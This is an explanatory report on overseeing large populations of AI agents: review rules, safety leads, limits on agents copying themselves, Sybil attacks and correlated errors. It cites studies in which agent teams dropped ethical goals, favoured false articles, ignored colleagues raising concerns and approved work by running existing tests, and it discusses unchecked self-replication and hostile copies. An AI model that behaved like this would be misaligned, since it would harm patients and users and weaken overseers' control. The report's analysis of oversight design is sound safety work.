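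Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, which accept a project once it has a set number of votes. The last row of the table shows a committee of this kind, which allows more good actions and fewer bad ones than a single reviewer but takes more than twice as many reviews. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes the same trade-off for intermediate forms in general.

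A company can also limit the grounds on which a reviewer may block an action. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) recommends requiring evidence for a veto when a short record can settle the question, such as whether an agent exceeded its budget or access rights. Letting reviewers block on broader grounds is easier to defend when the question is one of judgement, good proposals are rare and the reviewers are demonstrably skilled. The paper also suggests, without testing it, that a reviewer could block verifiable violations without anyone else's agreement but send other objections to a second vote or a person. Under that rule, a failed test would stop the company's release at once, while a reviewer who disliked the code would need someone else to agree.

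### Reviewers who know that others will check

All these figures hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently, so they don't apply to reviewers that share weights. Reviewers may also change their standards when they know someone else will check. Sah and Stiglitz let each reviewer choose how strict to be, and found that the best standard is lower when both must approve than when one approval is enough, because each can rely on the other to catch some mistakes. If two more lenient reviewers each approve 95% of good actions and 40% of bad ones, together they approve about 90% of good actions and 16% of bad ones. That is hardly better than one careful reviewer who approves 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones.

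This adjustment can change which rule is better. With fixed standards, a larger share of bad projects favours requiring both approvals. In one example where reviewers adjusted their standards, requiring only one approval did better when fewer than half of the projects were good. The company would benefit from setting its reviewing agents' standards explicitly and measuring them, so that the calculation in the table stays roughly valid.

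Human reviewers can become lenient through habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But if one request in ten were bad, users who approved 97% would be approving at least 70% of the bad ones. Anthropic could test for carelessness by occasionally inserting a request it knows to be bad and counting how many users reject it.

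### Harms that no single action shows

Suppose one agent deletes billing logs older than 90 days to save storage. Another moves refund claims to a new process that looks up the original charge in those logs. Both changes work as intended and pass review, but together they make the company refuse every claim for a charge older than 90 days. A stricter reviewer of either change would probably not have noticed the problem.

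Something similar happened in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where a team of agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract many views while keeping misinformation low. One agent wrote documentation that repeated this goal, while another wrote ranking code that moved articles up the list if they were likely to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% when a single agent did the same job.

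Across 12 software and consulting tasks, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than a single agent on business goals and worse on ethical standards. When a manager split up a task, the team tended to lose any constraint that was not written into the subtasks. Agents that raised ethical concerns got no response, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. Reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work.

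Single agents also refused more of the consulting jobs, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the difference on those tasks. The difference nearly vanished with the newer Opus 4.5 on the consulting tasks and one software task, but not on the recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent difference with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its teams worked badly.

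### Nine agents and a hundred patients

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, who had all worked on the earlier study, looked for the cause. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

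The agents had two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even a perfect program couldn't meet both goals, since treating 27 patients and discharging 73 would cost an average of $1,445. Within the budget, it could treat only 14. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

In the basic team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a coder. All nine agents ran on the same model and shared their files, but the coders couldn't message one another. The manager could read the files but had no tools for editing them. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

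The table shows how many more sepsis cases, in percentage points, each arrangement caught than the basic team, so the first column is the safety gap between a team and a single agent.

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +84.2 |
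| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the basic team missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than a single agent did. With Sonnet 4.6, the team and the single agent missed almost the same number. A company that tested either model only as a single agent could not have predicted how a team of nine would behave.

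### Diffusion of responsibility

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found in 1968 that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. In this diffusion of responsibility, each person leaves the problem to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that agents in a team do the same, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts to check. For each run, it recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, saw that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. It had to support every yes with a quotation.

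With Mythos Preview, the basic team was less likely than a single agent to test the complete program, to discover harm, and to try to fix the harm it did discover. Some agents said another agent should deal with the problem, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others ignored it.

In a regression on 1,054 runs, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than the basic team, averaged over the five models. The difference fell to 18.4 points after the researchers controlled for testing, to 16.8 after they added discovery, and to 3.9 after they added attempts at a fix. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

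That percentage is less certain than the gap. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the differences in safety. But they only observed, and did not assign, who tested and who fixed, so something else may have influenced both these behaviours and the result. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's outcome in advance, which might have biased its assessment despite the quotations. Still, diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation of the sepsis results, because the arrangements that restored testing and fixing generally also restored safety.

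An agent that ignores a fault in another agent's module isn't necessarily behaving badly. Developers train agents to keep to their instructions, and an agent that rewrote other agents' work whenever it disagreed would cause other problems. But a team of nine such agents can follow every instruction and still produce a program that sends sepsis patients home.

### Why a safety lead helped more than chat or review

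The group chat let agents ask about the connections between their parts and raise concerns. It helped a great deal with Mythos Preview, partly with Opus 4.7, and not at all with Opus 4.6. A chat lets agents report a problem, but somebody still has to look for it and act on it.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried three kinds of review: by a separate reviewer for each coder, by the other coders, and by the manager. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Each review still concerned one coder's submission. If eight modules each pass but the complete program misses half the patients, it isn't obvious which submission a reviewer should have rejected.

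Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole did not reliably help either. That instruction gave eight agents the same duty, so each could still expect another to carry it out. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager also failed, probably because a coder had to find a problem before it could report one.

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed it to change any file, whoever had written it. With Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, teams with a lead caught more sepsis cases than a single agent. With the other two models the lead helped less or not at all.

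The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work, and every coder received it. It seems to have helped by making coders more cautious within their own parts. It barely changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm, and the three behaviours account for only 6% of its benefit. Because the document and the lead work in different ways, a team can gain from having both. The combination was the most reliable, and it performed well even in the worst tenth of runs.

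These teams were safer partly because they spent more. Safety and low spending conflict, and a program that treated every patient would have a perfect safety score. With Mythos Preview, teams with a lead and a document caught about 25 percentage points more cases than a single agent, which some hospitals might consider excessive. A safety specification should therefore include limits on cost and delay, or the lead will have to decide those too.

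### A second program, consulting and other models

In the second software task, agents built a news recommender like the one in the earlier study. The gap was only about 3 percentage points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models, almost the reverse of the sepsis pattern. On average, the lead alone added only 1.5 points, the document 5.3, and the two together 8.5, compared with 12.4 for a single agent.

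Diffusion of responsibility explains less here. Agents in the basic team discovered harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task, and the three behaviours account for 16% of the single agent's advantage. Even a lead with the power to fix anything must first notice the harm, and a false article may be harder to recognise than a patient's death in a table of results.

In the consulting tasks, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote business proposals, some of them for dubious clients, such as a company trying to get around sanctions. Another model scored the proposals for ethics. With Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly worse than a single agent. Adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' scores above the single agent's, and adding a document raised them further. There were some gaps between teams and single agents with Opus 4.7, and smaller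 ones with the other models.

Every agent in these tests was a Claude model, so the remedies may not carry over to other families. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) found that model families responded differently when told that other agents had agreed on a wrong answer. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% when two simulated colleagues agreed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also abandoned correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. This is conformity rather than diffusion of responsibility, but a safety lead that conforms would be of little use. If the company uses such a model as lead, it should have the lead run its tests before it hears the other agents' views.

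### Awareness and authority in the same place

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that teams need to be aware of the safety goals for the whole system and have the authority to pursue them. Their results best fit a slightly stricter design rule, that the same agent should have both the awareness and the authority. In the basic team, the manager knew the whole task but couldn't edit files, while the coders could edit files but worked on single parts. The lead was the first agent with the duty to examine everything and clear permission to change it.

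The tests don't prove that a lead needs both the duty to look for problems and the power to fix them, because the lead received both in one set of instructions. Nobody tried a lead that could only report problems, or one that could change anything but had no particular duty to look for them. Cursor found that agents of equal status avoided hard problems, which is consistent with the test results.

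A theoretical argument also favors giving one agent the final say. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, count an agent as responsible for an outcome if at some point it could have prevented it whatever the others did. Suppose two reviewers must both approve a release. If a bad release goes ahead, both are responsible, because either could have blocked it, and each can blame the other. If the first reviewer rejects a good release, nobody is responsible, because neither reviewer could have guaranteed its approval.

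If one approval is enough, the same problems occur in reverse. When the first reviewer approves a bad release, nobody is responsible, since the second could have approved it anyway. When both reject a good release, both are responsible.

Naumov and Tao prove that if agents decide in turn and can see earlier decisions, only an "elected dictatorship" can avoid shared responsibility. In an elected dictatorship, however the process unfolds, some agent reaches a point where it alone can choose any of the outcomes. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that this is also the only arrangement that never leaves an outcome without a responsible agent. The agent with the final choice can differ from case to case, so the company could give one lead the final say on invoices and another the final say on refunds.

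Srinivasan and colleagues note that these theorems are about blame and their own tests are about behaviour, so neither result predicts the other. A company may also accept some shared blame in return for fewer disasters. In the earlier example, requiring two approvals let through only 4% of bad actions. For an irreversible payment, that protection is probably worth more than knowing exactly whom to blame.

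### If the safety lead fails

The company can handle a lead agent's crash by giving the lead a lease on the role, so that a deputy takes over if the lead doesn't renew it. A lead that keeps working but misses a serious fault is worse, because the other agents may have stopped looking for faults themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test what happens to a team whose lead is careless or compromised.

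Appointing a second lead as a precaution can bring back the original problem. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure. One fault can disable several guards at once, guards may leave the work to one another, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of these three effects.

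Suppose one lead catches 90% of unsafe releases. Two leads that are just as careful and work independently would together catch 99%. But if each checks less carefully because the other is there, and so catches only 68%, the pair catches about 90% (1 − 0.32²), no more than one lead alone. A deputy that has no duties until it takes over avoids this problem, and so does a second checker with a different job, such as replaying last month's invoices through the new code without knowing what the lead concluded.

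The lead's power to change any file is also a risk. If the lead can rewrite the payment code and approve its own change, one mistake or planted instruction can reach every customer. The company could let the lead block a release or restore an earlier version on its own, since both are easy to reverse, but require a second approval before the lead's own changes go live.

### Ten thousand agents instead of nine

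Nobody has tested a safety lead in a population anywhere near the company's size. Shen and colleagues tested software teams of two to eight agents and consulting teams of three to sixteen. With Opus 4.1, the software teams' average ethics scores were about 0.75 to 0.85 at every size, compared with 0.95 for a single agent. With Opus 4.5, the scores fell as teams grew. Teams this small provide little evidence about how 10,000 agents would behave.

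With one lead for every nine agents, the company would need about 1,100 leads. Each would know its own team's work, but nobody would answer for what happens between teams, which is where the refund problem with the deleted logs arose. Higher-level leads could cover the work between teams, but they would depend on summaries, which lose information.

But a lead doesn't have to read everyone's work. In the sepsis task, the crucial step was running the finished program on real patients, and the effort that takes depends on the program, not on how many agents wrote it. The company could make one lead responsible for a few tests of the whole system, such as checking whether a customer can still get a refund on a six-month-old purchase. Leads for invoices, refunds and accounts could each do the same for their own area. All 10,000 agents could read the same safety specification, but its owner would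 have to keep it short enough for them to use.

A named engineer should probably be responsible for what the top lead agent does, since an agent can't lose its job or be sued. How much of the lead's work the engineer can follow depends on how fast the agents act.

Testing the whole system also lets the lead trace a fault. If the agents save 7,000 changes an hour and the lead runs its tests every 15 minutes, each round covers 1,750 changes. When a test fails, the lead can check whether the fault is already in the version from halfway through the interval, then keep halving what remains. Eleven more tests are enough to find the change at which the fault first appeared. In the refund example, that would be whichever of the two changes came second, although its author had followed its instructions. The lead would still have to decide whether to restore the logs or alter the refund process, and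 it needs authority over both teams to do either.

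## Copying: when agents can create more agents

So far the company has had 10,000 agents because somebody chose that number. But many agents can now start other agents, and when they do, the size of the population depends on thousands of small decisions that no person makes.

### How an agent starts another

An agent usually starts another with a tool call, the same way it opens a file. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains how this works in Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent writes a message describing a task, and the software starts a sub-agent that sees this message and some standing instructions but none of the earlier conversation. Only the sub-agent's final report goes back to its parent, the agent that started it. A parent can also start a fork, a copy that inherits the whole conversation. This suits jobs that would need a long explanation, such as trying a second fix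 after the parent has spent an hour studying the code. An agent that is running out of room in its context window can also hand its notes to a fresh copy and stop.

The model often decides when to start another agent. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes a design in which the model decides when to start a sub-agent, what to give it and when to collect the result. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) reports that a later version added a "proactive" mode, in which Codex may start them whenever it judges that they would help. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), Claude can write and run a program that coordinates a group of agents.

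The people in charge still choose the model, the instructions and the limits, but not how many agents run. An engineer who tells the lead agent for refunds to check every affected customer might get five sub-agents or 500. OpenAI warns that if sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, a broad instruction to delegate can set off repeated rounds of new agents.

### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose each agent creates m others on average before it finishes, and the new agents behave the same way. One starting agent creates m agents, these create m², and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) if m is below one.

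| Average number each agent creates (m) | Expected total per starting agent | Expected total from 10,000 starting agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 or more | No finite bound | No finite bound |

The total is very sensitive to m when m is close to one, and m is hard to measure precisely. If the number of agents each one creates follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of independent events, counting the creations of 10,000 agents gives m with a standard error of about 0.01. An m of 0.99 leads to about a million agents and an m of 1.01 leads to unlimited growth, yet the two values are only two standard errors apart.

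Tree sizes also vary widely around the average. With m at 0.9 and the same distribution, 41% of starting agents create no others, and nearly 2% produce trees of more than 100 agents.

In a chain of handovers, each agent creates one successor, so m is exactly one. Only one agent runs at a time, but the chain can continue forever. That is fine if every copy makes progress, but *LCM* (2026) describes the case where none does, because each agent passes its entire task to a new agent with identical instructions.

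If agents start others fast enough to double the population every ten minutes, one agent becomes 10,000 in about 2 hours 13 minutes and a million 66 minutes later. If no agents stop, half of them are always less than ten minutes old, so a list of agents that is ten minutes out of date omits half the population. Growth ends at the latest when the computers or the money run out, but the company would want it to end much sooner.

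### Limits on number and depth

Designers often limit how many sub-agents each agent may start and how many levels of sub-agents are allowed. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists the open-source agent's defaults as five active sub-agents per agent and five levels. Together, these small limits allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents under a single main agent. Raising the per-agent limit to its maximum of 20 allows 3,368,420.

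A limit on depth alone is even weaker. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), every sub-agent can start others just as its parent can, down to a default limit of three levels. If each agent above the lowest level started 100 others, the three levels would contain just over a million agents.

*LCM* replaces the depth limit with a rule that each handover must shrink the task. This prevents an endless chain of handovers, and LCM's developers saw no runaway delegation in their tests. But the rule doesn't keep the number of agents small. An agent with 10,000 invoices to check could keep one and pass on 9,999, and the next agent could do the same, until 10,000 agents had each checked one invoice.

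Counting agents across a whole job is safer. By default, Claude Code allows 20 sub-agents to run at once in a session, whichever agent started them. But it doesn't limit how many may run one after another, so if each took six minutes, a session could run 4,800 in a day. The limit also has exceptions. For example, a finished sub-agent that resumes work takes up a place even if none is free. The programs that Claude writes to coordinate agents have a firmer limit of 16 agents at once and 1,000 in total per run, according to *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*.

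### Budgets that a parent must divide

Suppose the company lets every agent spend $10 on computing and start ten others with the same allowance. The table compares this per-agent limit with a shared limit of $1,000 for the first agent and all its descendants.

| Levels of sub-agents | Agents | Most they can spend at $10 each | Most they can spend with $1,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10 | $10 |
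| 1 | 11 | $110 | $110 |
| 2 | 111 | $1,110 | $1,000 |
| 3 | 1,111 | $11,110 | $1,000 |
| 4 | 11,111 | $111,110 | $1,000 |

With the limit per agent, spending grows about tenfold with each level even though no agent breaks the rule.

To enforce the total, the company can make every parent pay for its sub-agents out of its own budget. If the first agent has $1,000, it might keep $10 and give ten sub-agents $99 each. Each of these might keep $9 and give ten more agents $9 each. However the agents divide the money, their shares can't add up to more than $1,000. The company sets the total once, and after that parents can start new agents without asking anyone.

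*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states that the combined budgets of a parent's sub-agents must not exceed what the parent has left. The software must process requests one at a time. Otherwise, a parent with $99 left could start two sub-agents with $60 each at the same moment, because the software would check each request against the full $99.

In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend themselves, a parent agent lends part of its computing allowance to a child and gets it back when the child retires. If the loan is money, a designer should return only the unspent part. Otherwise, a parent could lend the same $9 to a hundred children in turn, and each could spend it. A place in the headcount can be returned in full, because it becomes free when the child stops.

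One drawback of dividing the budget is that the refunds branch may run out while the invoicing branch has plenty left, and somebody then has to move the money. The company could keep a reserve at the top of the hierarchy, and agents would have to request money from it.

### Permissions that can only shrink

The rule that an agent can't pass on broader authority than it received matters more when agents can be copied, because one mistake in a parent's permissions can spread to thousands of descendants. *The Agent Operating System* applies the rule to the actions an agent may take, the records it may use, its budget and the date its permission expires. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds ceilings, including on the number of irreversible effects and the sensitivity of the data. These ceilings can fall but not rise as work is passed down, and the surrounding software calculates them, so an agent can't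 negotiate its own.

*L3M* treats starting agents as a separate permission. An agent may be barred from starting others, allowed to start only children that end when the call that started them returns, or allowed to start lasting ones. The company could give most of its writing agents the second setting, to let them get help with a repair without enlarging the permanent population.

Some tools in everyday use don't follow the rule strictly. OpenClaw's sub-agents can fall back on login details that all agents share, and no setting prevents this. In Codex, if a user turns off approval requests during a session, new sub-agents inherit that choice even if their own files set a stricter default. In Claude Code, a lasting permission that the user grants to a background sub-agent applies to the whole session, including the sub-agent's parent. These behaviors may be convenient for one programmer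 with a few agents, but they would be a serious weakness in a company running 10,000 agents.

Even strict shrinking of permissions limits what each agent may do, but not how much all of them do together. If a deploying agent may release ten updates an hour and starts 20 copies with the same permission, the group may release 210 an hour. The company therefore also needs limits on the group's total activity.

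### A register of copies and ceilings for all of them

The company can't enforce a ceiling for a group unless it knows which copies exist and which agent started each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for legally recognised registers of AI agents, includes a detailed design for tracking this.

One proposal starts from an old common-law rule that a person acting for someone else may not hand that authority to a third person without consent. The rule doesn't apply to AI agents, but the proponents argue that the reason for it applies even more strongly to them, because an agent can create others faster than anyone could review them. The person responsible for an agent would therefore consent in advance, in a document that software can enforce. The document would state whether the agent may copy itself and for what purpose, how many copies it may make,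 how many generations of copies are allowed, which models and computers the copies may run on, and how long their credentials last.

Software checks each new copy against this document before the copy starts. The copy gets its own entry in the register, under the agent that created it. It also gets a credential derived from its creator's, which can't grant broader permissions than the original. Banks and other organisations that take part refuse to deal with a copy that has no entry. A register can't prevent someone from running an unregistered copy on computers outside the system.

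A separate document sets ceilings for the whole collection. One ceiling limits requests for a human decision, which can increase as agents are copied. Suppose the company's fifty engineers can answer a total of 500 requests an hour, and each of its 10,000 agents sends one every 20 hours. The engineers can just keep up. If the number of agents doubles, the engineers get 1,000 requests an hour and fall further behind every hour. Under the proposal, the collection's limit would stay at 500. If requests exceeded it, the software would restrict what the agents may do or suspend further copying until a person had caught up. An agent may not approve a request from a copy it created.

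Suspending copying is sensible because it deals with the cause of the overload. An urgent request could still wait behind hundreds of trivial ones, so the company would have to reserve some of the engineers' time for emergencies.

The proposal is untested. Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to compare the same rules for every copy with a combination of collective and individual controls.

A collective ceiling can also apply to risk. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) gives a whole tree of agents one risk budget that they can divide but not copy. Suppose the company accepts a 1% chance of a serious failure in a job, and each release carries a risk of at most 0.1%. The tree may then make up to ten releases, however many agents it contains. The 1% limit holds even if the failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate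 chances.

The budget requires correct risk estimates for the requests that agents actually make. Suppose half of all possible releases are harmless and the other half carry a 2% risk, so the average is 1%. If parent agents ask for releases only in the difficult cases, where the risk is 2%, a budget based on the average allows twice as much risk as the company intended.

### When members of a network can multiply

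Networked designs have an additional problem with copying, because votes, reputations and bids depend on members being scarce and distinct. Suppose 100 agents vote on whether to release the new tax code, and 60 are against it. If one of the 40 supporters starts 21 copies of itself, which all agree with it, the release wins by 61 votes to 60. This can happen without any ill will. If the refunds team has started 300 copies to clear a backlog and the invoicing team has only 100, the refunds team can win every vote between them.

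Bidding has the same weakness. An agent with 50 copies can send 51 bids for a task. If the manager gives the task to three bidders so that it can compare their work, it may unknowingly choose one agent and two of its copies.

Using many false identities in this way is called a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed why a network of strangers can't reliably prevent it. If each newcomer must complete a resource-intensive task, such as solving a computing puzzle, an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 100 members. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same computers to get any number of false members accepted, one after another. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve this either, because if three members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, three false members can admit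 any number of others.

Copying also undermines the rule that a group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. If one agent in a group of 10,000 were hostile, and it and its copies doubled in number every ten minutes, then after just over two hours the group would have more hostile agents than it could tolerate.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied an open register of agents on three blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single organisation runs. Anyone could register agents and rate those of others, and by mid-May 2026 the register had more than 170,000 entries. Depending on the blockchain, 59% to 91% of the reviewers behaved like coordinated false identities. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six cents. After Xiong and colleagues removed the suspicious reviews, 16% of the rated agents on one blockchain had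 no valid reviews left, as did 78% and 87% on the other two.

The number of entries was also a poor guide to the number of working agents, since only 3% to 15% had a valid file listing a service other agents could contact. A register that anyone can add entries to for almost nothing is therefore of little use for counting agents or judging their reputations.

### Remedies and the authority they need

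The table compares four ways to stop copies from gaining influence.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Remaining weakness | Who gains authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Agents can't pose as others | One owner can hold many valid identities | Whoever issues or recognises the credentials |
| One vote per owner | Extra copies bring no extra votes | An owner can register under several names | Whoever decides who counts as an owner |
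| Votes weighted by resources | False members are no longer cheap | Richer owners have more influence | Whoever decides which resources count |
| Central issuer of identities | Each member gets only one identity | The issuer may make mistakes or cause delays | The issuer |

Verifying each agent's identity is not enough, because every copy may have a genuine one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists swarms of individually valid identities among the threats an identity system has to handle.

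Some systems give new members' votes very little weight until those members have done useful work. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) does this for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge, but warns that an attacker can create thousands of agents at almost no cost. If a newcomer's vote counts for a hundredth of a full one, 1,000 new copies together have as much weight as ten established members. *Deliberative Curation* therefore also calls for registration costs for each operator and limits on how fast new identities may appear.

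Weighting by resources needs the least central authority. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from past payments. A provider's rating for a given buyer depends on payments that link the provider to a network the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times as hard as with a standard method based on similar buyers' choices. Nobody has to issue identities, but everyone has to accept the same record of payments, and a new buyer has no trusted network to start from.

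A central issuer of identities is the only remedy that could end Sybil attacks completely, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*. The issuer has to ensure that nobody gets two identities, which in practice means checking by hand or in person, and it has to cancel lost and stolen identities. Douceur notes that networks may implicitly depend on a central authority. For example, a system that identifies members by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses, and can become insecure if they change how they allocate them.

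For the company, an issuer is the obvious choice. The company's software starts every copy, so it can record which agent each one came from and give each original agent and its descendants a single shared vote. If the company's 10,000 agents came from 50 original ones, there would be 50 votes, and the refunds team could no longer win by adding agents. But agents in a networked design would then depend on a central record to identify their peers. Companies that deal with one another would also have to agree on an issuer they all trust.

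### How freely agents should copy themselves

When agents can copy themselves without approval, they don't have to wait in a queue for it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, requires a person to sign for every new sub-agent. If each signature took 30 seconds, signing for 10,000 new agents would take 83 hours of work, or 100 minutes if all fifty engineers did nothing else. In that time, an agent that could start 100 copies by itself might have searched 100 sets of logs and found the cause of the bad invoices.

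Counting an agent against the risk budget as soon as it is created can also discourage useful search. Wang simulated a parent that tries several candidate solutions and carries out the most promising one. If every candidate used some of the risk budget from the start, the parent could try only five. If only the chosen one did, the best number to try was 14, and the average result was 5.75% better, even after a deduction for the extra candidates. The numbers are artificial, but the reasoning is sound as long as the candidates really can't do any harm.

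That condition is hard to meet. Even in a sealed test area, copies can use up all the computing power. If the seal is imperfect, they may read private data or change files that other agents rely on. They also cost money, even on jobs where extra agents add little.

Free copying is most dangerous when the copies inherit the power to act. In another of Wang's models, each agent with this power has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. If each creates an average of 0.6 others with the same power, the chance of a disaster somewhere in the resulting tree of agents is 1.2%. At an average of 1.0 it is 9.7%, and at 1.4 it is 51.9%. Making every agent 500 times safer cuts the 1.2% to 0.0025%, but the 51.9% only to 51.1%, because even very rare accidents eventually happen in a tree that never stops growing. Real trees stop growing, so the exact figures won't carry over. Still, it seems clear that safer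 agents can't make up for unlimited growth in the number that can act.

Agents can create many search-only copies without the number of acting agents growing indefinitely, as long as few of those copies gain the power to act. For example, if each acting agent makes three copies and one in four copies gains that power, each acting agent produces an average of 0.75 new acting agents. Starting from one acting agent, the expected total is four, including the first.

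The company could therefore let its writing agents start copies freely within a fixed computing budget, while keeping the number of credentials for the live system at 500. A deploying agent that needed help could start a copy to run tests, but the copy would have no credential of its own. If an emergency required a 501st credential, an engineer would have to issue it.

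## Shared weights: when the agents are the same model

Agents that share weights tend to make the same mistakes and the same choices. This weakens any control that relies on agents checking one another, and causes trouble when agents need to do different things. But shared weights also allow the company to test and correct all its agents as one model.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

A language model's output is usually partly random, so two copies can respond differently to the same input. But the copies share the weights that determine how likely each response is. Suppose the law requires the company to round the tax once per invoice, and an agent writes code that rounds it on every line. If the model makes this mistake once in twenty attempts, a second copy reviewing the code will probably catch it. If the model has learned the rule wrongly, nearly every copy will approve the code.

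The correlation between errors, r, measures how far two agents' mistakes coincide. It is 0 if one agent's mistakes don't help to predict the other's, and 1 if both always err on the same cases. When n agents judge the same cases, their effective number of independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If each agent's error has variance σ², the average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m. The average of n correlated errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is larger because each error partly repeats the others. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

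| Correlation (r) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With r = 0.2, 10,000 agents count as about five, and no number of agents can count as more than 1/r.

The formula applies when many agents judge the same question. If the company's 2,500 testing agents each check a different change, they still do the work of 2,500 agents, but correlation affects how much the number of missed faults varies. Say 100 changes contain the same kind of rounding fault, and each tester has a 20% chance of missing it. On average 20 faults get through, whatever r is. With independent testers, the number is nearly always between 12 and 28. With r = 1, there is an 80% chance that none gets through and a 20% chance that all 100 do.

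Correlation also affects the choice between requiring one approval and requiring two. In the earlier example, each reviewer approved 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. If their errors have correlation r, both approve a bad action with probability 0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8, and similar formulas give the other columns.

| Correlation (r) | Both must approve: good / bad allowed | One is enough: good / bad allowed |
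|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% / 4% | 99% / 36% |
| 0.2 | 83% / 7% | 97% / 33% |
| 0.5 | 86% / 12% | 95% / 28% |
| 1 | 90% / 20% | 90% / 20% |

If the reviewers always agree, the company's choice of rule makes no difference, and it is paying for a second review that never changes the result.

### How far the errors of real models coincide

Most measurements compare different models rather than copies of one model, and even different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same skill would have been right 99.99%. Changing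 the prompt or the amount of randomness in the output made little difference.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on picking the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, even though the models come from three different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) gives figures for 21 judges of online shopping labels, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives figures for forecasts by three companies' models.

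| Source | Judges | Correlation (r) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10, from five open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
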